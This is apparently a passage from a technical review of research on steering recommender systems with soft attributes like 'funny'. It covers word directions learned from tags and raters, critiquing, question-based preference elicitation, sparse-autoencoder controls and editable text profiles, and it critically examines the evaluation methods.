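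Göpfert and colleagues learned directions from MovieLens tags and tested them on the 36 attributes that were also common tags. They also learned directions for all 60 attributes from the raters' comparisons. In each of five rounds, they trained on 80 raters and tested on the other 20. The table shows gamma, with the share of agreeing pairs in brackets.

| Learned from | Method | One direction | Separate senses | Average number of senses |
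|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Logistic regression | 0.226 (61%) | 0.336 (67%) | 1.8 |
| Tags | RankNet | 0.199 (60%) | 0.388 (69%) | 2.4 |
| Tags | LambdaRank | 0.191 (60%) | 0.379 (69%) | 2.5 |
| Tags | Logistic regression, inner layer | 0.238 (62%) | 0.329 (66%) | 1.9 |
| Tags | RankNet, inner layer | 0.216 (61%) | 0.339 (67%) | 2.0 |
| Tags | LambdaRank, inner layer | 0.203 (60%) | 0.371 (69%) | 2.4 |
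| Raters | RankNet | 0.523 (76%) | 0.667 (83%) | 4.2 |
| Raters | LambdaRank | 0.522 (76%) | 0.672 (84%) | 4.2 |

Success at predicting tags is evidently a poor guide to whether a method orders films as people do. A single direction learned from tags orders about 60% of pairs as raters do, where chance would give 50%. RankNet had ordered 80% of pairs correctly on MovieLens, though the two tests used different words and embeddings. Balog and colleagues had already found an even larger drop. Their simplest method, which searched film reviews for the attribute's name, scored 0.800 on a test built from tags (90% of pairs correct) and 0.110 on the raters' comparisons (about 55%).

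Learning from the raters' comparisons helps far more than any change of method. A single direction learned this way reaches 76% on raters who took no part in the training. The test films come from the same 300 popular titles as the training films, so the test doesn't cover obscure films. An earlier method by Balog's group, which also learns one direction per word from the raters, scored 0.485 (74%). Its different fitting procedure or smaller embeddings could account for the small difference.

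The paper also compares its tag-based directions with two older methods that learned from reviews and scored 0.194 and 0.200. Those scores are averages over all 60 attributes, while the new ones cover only the 36 that are popular tags. The slight advantage of logistic regression over the older methods may therefore reflect an easier set of words.

Gamma also allows logistic regression and RankNet to be compared on a common scale for the first time outside the simulation. With one direction per word, logistic regression scores slightly higher, at 0.226 against 0.199 for RankNet. The difference is too small to mean much, since changing the number of negative examples alone moved logistic regression's score between 0.205 and 0.234. But RankNet no longer has the clear lead it had on MovieLens.

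Boutilier and his colleagues infer that differences in threshold play a small role in the raters' judgments. But these judgments could hardly have shown such differences, because the raters were asked only whether one film was more violent than another, not whether a film was violent. The result shows only that allowing for thresholds in the tag data did not produce better directions.

### Picking the best sense for each rater

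Separating senses raised RankNet's gamma from 0.199 to 0.388, the strongest evidence in the paper that real people mean different things by the same word. The raters were not MovieLens users, so the method had no tags to show which sense each rater used. Göpfert and colleagues gave each rater the sense that best explained their rankings, then scored it on the same rankings. They do not discuss the advantage this gives to words with several senses. With three senses, the method has three chances to match a rater and counts only the best, instead of the one chance it has with a single direction.

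A rough calculation shows how large this advantage can be. If a rater sorts eleven films, including the reference film, into groups of four, four and three, and two directions order the films at random, each direction's gamma averages zero, with a standard deviation of about a third. The better of the two gammas averages about 0.19, which is also RankNet's gain from separate senses.

The match is a coincidence, because real senses of a word are not random directions. They resemble each other, which reduces the gain from choosing among them, but some words had three or four senses, which increases it. The gains in the table rise almost in step with the average number of senses, from around 0.1 for methods that found fewer than two to almost 0.19 for those that found about two and a half. One would expect this if the senses were real, but also if the gain came from choosing a sense after the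 fact. One could separate the two explanations by choosing each rater's sense using half of the films and scoring it on the other half, or by checking whether random groups of users produce a similar gain. The paper reports neither test.

The improvement from 0.523 to 0.667 for directions learned from raters probably has the same weakness. The paper does not explain how a sense was chosen for the 20 raters in each test group. The method learns a rater's sense of a word only from how that rater uses it, so the only evidence of these raters' senses was the comparisons being scored.

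### How many senses a word has

The number of senses the method finds depends heavily on how the directions are fitted, which casts doubt on whether it is counting meanings that people really hold. With logistic regression, 21 of the 36 words had a single sense, but with RankNet, using the same tags from the same users, only four did.

Learning from raters produced even more senses per attribute. Each of the 60 attributes averaged at least 2.5 senses over the five rounds, and most averaged around four or five. This includes "scary" and "gory", on which raters hardly ever contradicted each other. With four senses and 80 training raters, there are only about 20 raters per sense, each of whom sorted about ten films.

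Some of these senses may not reflect different meanings of the word. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that a second direction can partly make up for an attribute that does not follow a straight line in the embedding space, which would explain why inner layers no longer helped once the method could separate senses. Other senses may fit the quirks of a few raters. The paper does not list the films that each sense ranks highest, so readers cannot check whether the senses found for "funny" correspond to anything like satire and slapstick.

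## Tests of user control, and other ways to steer a recommender

A direction that orders films imperfectly may still help a viewer change what a recommender shows. Göpfert and colleagues tested this with critiquing. A viewer who does not accept any film on the slate offers a critique, such as "more funny". The system then moves the user's embedding *p* along the word's direction *v* and ranks the catalog again:

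*p* ← *p* + α*v* for "more", or *p* ← *p* − α*v* for "less"

The film embeddings stay fixed. The step size α shrinks over successive critiques, which keeps the system from cycling through the same slates.

Suppose a user's embedding is (0.5, 0.5), a slapstick film's is (0.9, 0.1) and a satire's is (0.1, 0.9). Both films start with a predicted rating of 0.5. The user asks for something "more funny", and the system takes a step of 0.4.

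| Direction used for "funny" | User's new embedding | Slapstick film | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slapstick (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Satire (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Pooled (0.71, 0.71) | (0.78, 0.78) | 0.78 | 0.78 |

If the system has inferred from past tags that this user means slapstick, the slapstick film moves well ahead. The pooled direction raises both films equally and leaves them tied. A shared meaning is still useful, because it would lift both films above a drama with little humor of either kind.

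A film's new predicted rating is *p* · *q* + α(*v* · *q*), which is the old rating plus a bonus proportional to the film's score for the word. Errors in the direction *v* therefore directly affect the recommendations. The bonus also does not depend on the slate, so "less violent" has the same effect whether the user was looking at ten war films or ten family films, even though the phrase means less violent than the films shown.

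### Simulated critiques

Göpfert and colleagues tested the update on simulated users. Each user knows how much they would like any item on the slate and how much of each attribute the item has. A user accepts an item if they like it enough. Otherwise, they compare the slate's average with an imagined ideal item and choose the word that would most reduce the difference. The ideal item need not exist, since real users don't know everything in a catalog.

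In the synthetic population, slates had 10 items and users could make up to 25 critiques. The authors measured how much the user would like the best item on each slate, as if the user could always spot it, and how much they would like an average item, as if they picked at random. Both measures rose with more critiques and then leveled off in every version of the experiment. They rose faster and ended higher with directions from the ranking methods, RankNet and LambdaRank, than with those from logistic regression. The authors plot these results as curves and give no figures for the gains.

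Only one of the critiquing tests checked whether personal meanings improve recommendations. It reused the simulated word with three clearly separate senses. When users preferred moderate amounts of an attribute, LambdaRank with separate senses led to better slates than LambdaRank with one direction, even though the word's senses were only three of the 25 properties users cared about.

A more realistic test used MovieLens users who had rated at least 50 films and treated their learned embeddings as their true tastes. The system started from the average embedding instead of each user's own. Four sets of directions for the 164 tags led to similar gains in how much users would like an average film on the slate. LambdaRank with directions from an inner layer did best on the other measures, which included the share of recommended films that users had rated above three stars.

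These simulated users shared the system's own meaning of every word, which the authors admit gives the system "some advantage". The advantage is considerable, because a simulated user picks whichever direction leads most usefully toward their own embedding, and the words serve only as labels for 164 directions in a 50-dimensional space. Random directions with made-up names could also have brought the user closer to that embedding. The test shows that the update works when user and system agree on what a word means, but not how often they agree. It also gave each word only one meaning.

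### When the system asks the questions

A user may not know which critique would help. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, had the system choose the questions instead. Boutilier is the last-named author of this paper too. It compares three types of question:

- An item question shows a slate and asks which film the user prefers.
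- An attribute question asks whether the user would prefer films that are, for example, more or less thought-provoking than those on the slate.
- An item-plus-attribute question asks the user to pick a film and then say whether they would like more or less of an attribute than it has.

The system does not store a single embedding for the user. It keeps a probability distribution over possible embeddings, partly because a person's tastes vary with mood, activity and place. Each answer makes some embeddings more likely and others less so, according to Bayes' rule:

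P(*p* | answer) ∝ P(answer | *p*) × P(*p*)

To apply the rule, the system needs to know how likely each answer would be from a user with embedding *p*. For an attribute question, Biyik and colleagues assume that the user compares an ideal film *t* with the slate's average *s*:

P("more") = Φ((*v* · *t* − *v* · *s*)/σ)

Here σ is the amount of noise in the answers and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike the critiquing update, this formula depends on the slate. The answer "more" is strong evidence of a taste for violence if the films shown are already very violent, but weak evidence if they are all gentle.

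The system chooses a question by estimating each one's expected value of information, which is how much the user's answer is expected to improve the best recommendation. Suppose a user is equally likely to have the embedding (1, 0), a taste for slapstick, or (0, 1), a taste for satire. Each of the two films from before then has an expected rating of 0.5. If the system asks which film the user prefers, and people answer correctly nine times out of ten, the better film's expected rating afterward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the question is worth 0.32. Asking "Would you like something funnier?" is worth nothing if both kinds of user would say yes, because the answer would not change the recommendation.

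Boutilier's 2009 work on "safe" cars applied the same idea to the worst case, while this system works with averages. In a simulation, questions chosen by expected value of information led to better recommendations than questions chosen only to reduce uncertainty about the user.

On MovieLens, Biyik and colleagues used 16 simulated users and slates of five films, and measured ranking quality with NDCG, a score that gives most credit for putting the best films near the top. Asking about both items and attributes improved NDCG by 10–20% over asking about items alone, though it required two answers per round instead of one. Asking only about attributes did worst. They suggest this is because some properties that matter to users have no tag, so users can reveal a taste for them only by choosing films. If so, attribute questions work better as a supplement to item questions than as a replacement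 for them.

Choosing questions carefully also helped less than one might expect, since random questions did fairly well. The paper suggests that a mixture of random and optimized questions may be the most practical choice.

Another experiment simulated uncertainty about what words mean by drawing each word's "true" direction at random around the learned one. A system that accounted for this uncertainty ranked films up to 10–20% better than one that treated every learned direction as exact. However, the researchers gave the first system the size of the variation, which a real system would have to estimate from sparse tags.

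The paper explicitly sets personal meanings aside. Its system becomes more cautious about a word whose meaning is uncertain, but it does not learn from a person's answers what that person means by the word. If a user takes "funny" to mean satirical, the system will treat the mismatch in their answers as noise or misjudge their tastes. Biyik and colleagues name questions about personal meanings as future work, as do Göpfert and colleagues.

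### Putting an embedding into words

The system learns about the user through critiques and questions. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023), Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, with Boutilier again the last-named author, instead trained a language model to describe the system's embeddings to people in ordinary English. They added a small network, the adapter, that converts an embedding into the form the language model uses to represent words, so a prompt can contain an embedding in place of a film's title. They trained the adapter first, with the language model fixed, and then trained both together.

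A larger language model wrote the training examples. It generated summaries, reviews and comparisons of films from their titles, and a ten-point profile of each user from five films they had rated highly and five they had rated poorly. The smaller model had to produce the same text from the embedding alone.

For each of 24 film tasks, 100 people scored the results from 0 to 1. Summaries scored 0.87 for consistency with the plot, but comparisons of what two films had in common scored only 0.37. These scores show little about what ratings contain, because the film embeddings came from plot descriptions and reviews, though the user embeddings came from ratings.

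Tennenholtz and colleagues also moved embeddings along word directions, for instance to make a film funnier or to give a user a stronger taste for cartoonish films. The further they moved a film, the less well its description matched its new position, but moving a user further made the user's profile a better predictor of what the recommender would rank highly. They suspect that large steps produce extreme users, who are interested in almost nothing but funny films and are therefore easy to predict. Critiquing could produce the same extreme profiles, even though a viewer who asks three times for something funnier has probably not lost interest in everything else.

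A readable profile could show users how a critique has changed the system's picture of them, and let them object. Tennenholtz and colleagues did not test this, and nobody edited a profile to change recommendations. They also used one shared direction per word, although they learned it with Göpfert and colleagues' procedure, which can separate a word's senses.

### Concepts without a starting vocabulary

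All of these methods start with a word and look for its direction, while a sparse autoencoder starts with the embeddings. It is a network that turns each embedding into a new, usually longer list of numbers, then reconstructs the original from that list. Training pushes most of the new numbers to zero, so each of the others tends to represent one recognizable feature, which researchers name afterward.

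In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) applied this to both user and item embeddings. They trained the autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predictions as well as the embeddings. A language model then named each feature from the items that activated it most. In one film recommender, all of the top 50 films for the "comedy" and "horror" features belonged to those genres, compared with 52% for "crime". Other features tracked popularity or a period, such as 1990s action films.

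In their main demonstration of control, Arviv and colleagues raised one feature in Bob Dylan's embedding until he was recommended to people who mostly listen to metal, pop or electronic music. This gives control to whoever runs the service, not the listener. The researchers call their interventions preliminary.

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, aimed more directly at steering. They placed a sparse autoencoder inside a recommender and used MovieLens tags to label its 8,192 features, or "knobs". Turning a knob blends it with the user's existing profile:

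new profile = (1 − α) × old profile + α × knob

For one user who liked classic Hollywood films and musicals, setting α to 0.15 for "love story" brought up *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*. To test this more widely, Spišák and colleagues hid some of each user's films, found the tag that stood out most among them, and turned the matching knob. With one type of recommender, mild steering produced more films with that tag and kept the recommendations relevant. With another, one way of matching tags to knobs failed completely because many tags shared the same knob.

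The tags that matched particular knobs most clearly were mostly names, such as Quentin Tarantino and James Bond, while "boring" was among the worst matches. Such names are hard attributes that a catalog could list, whereas "boring" is a soft attribute on which raters in the SoftAttributes dataset also disagreed unusually often. Knobs may therefore be least reliable for words like "boring", where they would be most useful.

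Neither study gives a word different meanings for different users. Sparse features might avoid part of this problem. If slapstick and satire had separate controls, a viewer could choose one without using the word "funny". But if a viewer did ask for "funny", the system would still have to work out which control they meant, and neither study tests that step.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), from Amazon, show a less welcome use of the same technique in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*. They split user embeddings into named patterns of behavior and searched for groups of people by description. On a public dataset of purchases by 5,027 US consumers, searches for new parents and recent movers found them at 5.3 times the base rate on average. They warn that this makes sensitive facts easier to infer, but add that a company could also find and remove the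 features that reveal them. Their method describes users but does not model what users mean by words.

### Profiles that users can edit

Another approach replaces the hidden user embedding with text. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, by Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), one model describes each item from its image, audio or trailer, and another condenses the descriptions of a user's past items into a written profile. The recommender uses this profile to rank items, so editing the text changes the results. Writing a profile takes about 10 to 13 seconds on one high-end processor, but generating recommendations from it takes about 20 milliseconds.

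The loss in accuracy from switching to text profiles varies widely. With one standard film recommender, NDCG fell from 0.515 to 0.496, while TEARS, an earlier system with editable profiles, scored 0.484. With another recommender, on a dataset of songs, NDCG fell by more than a quarter, from 0.452 to 0.327.

To test control, Öncel and colleagues had a language model add a genre to each profile or remove one, and counted how many of the top 20 films belonged to that genre before and after. That number generally rose or fell as intended, and by more than with TEARS. But rewriting "enjoys horror" as "dislikes horror" consistently reduced the number of horror films only when the training profiles included dislikes, taken from low ratings. This matters for requests such as "less violent", because Göpfert and colleagues learned their directions only from films that people liked.

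A user could express a personal meaning in text, for example by writing "funny, by which I mean dry political satire", and the system would not have to guess it from past tags. The edits on film profiles involved only 18 genres, so whether the recommender would respond correctly is unknown. The text encoder is the same for everyone, so a user who writes only "funny" gets the word's usual meaning.

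### Live users and products

None of the steering experiments described here gave a live user control. Göpfert and colleagues and Biyik and colleagues used simulated users, Öncel and colleagues had a language model make the edits, and Spišák and colleagues chose which control to adjust based on films that users had already watched. Participants in the study by Tennenholtz and colleagues judged written descriptions and did not steer a recommender. Göpfert and colleagues call further study with real critiques "critical", and Biyik and colleagues also call for experiments with real users.

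Tests with simulated users probably make control look easier than it would be for real people. They assume that users know what they want, choose the most useful word, keep the same tastes throughout and have the patience to make 25 critiques. A real person might change their mind partway through, or reject a slate without being able to say why.

There is some evidence that people benefit from control over recommendations. Spišák and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that users accept recommendations more readily when they have some influence over them, and mention a music interface with adjustable settings such as "danceability". These systems did not learn what words mean to each user, so they support giving users control more than they support learning personal meanings.

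Steering a recommender by clicks alone appears to be slow. In *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had simulated users try to bring up chosen items only by clicking. After 20 rounds on MovieLens, the simulated users had found only 6.8% of the film noir titles and 6.4% of the romances. With up to 200 rounds, the best group leveled off at about 55% of its target items. Zhou and colleagues did not compare clicks with critiques, but their results suggest that letting users steer with words the recommender understands could save them considerable effort.

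Öncel and colleagues note that Instagram lets people adjust and reset the interests it uses to recommend Reels, its short videos. This shows that a large company sees a use for such controls, but it is not evidence that Instagram learns word meanings from embeddings. Göpfert and colleagues report results on simulated and public research data and do not describe a product that uses their method. Most of them worked at Google, but that alone does not show that Google has adopted it.
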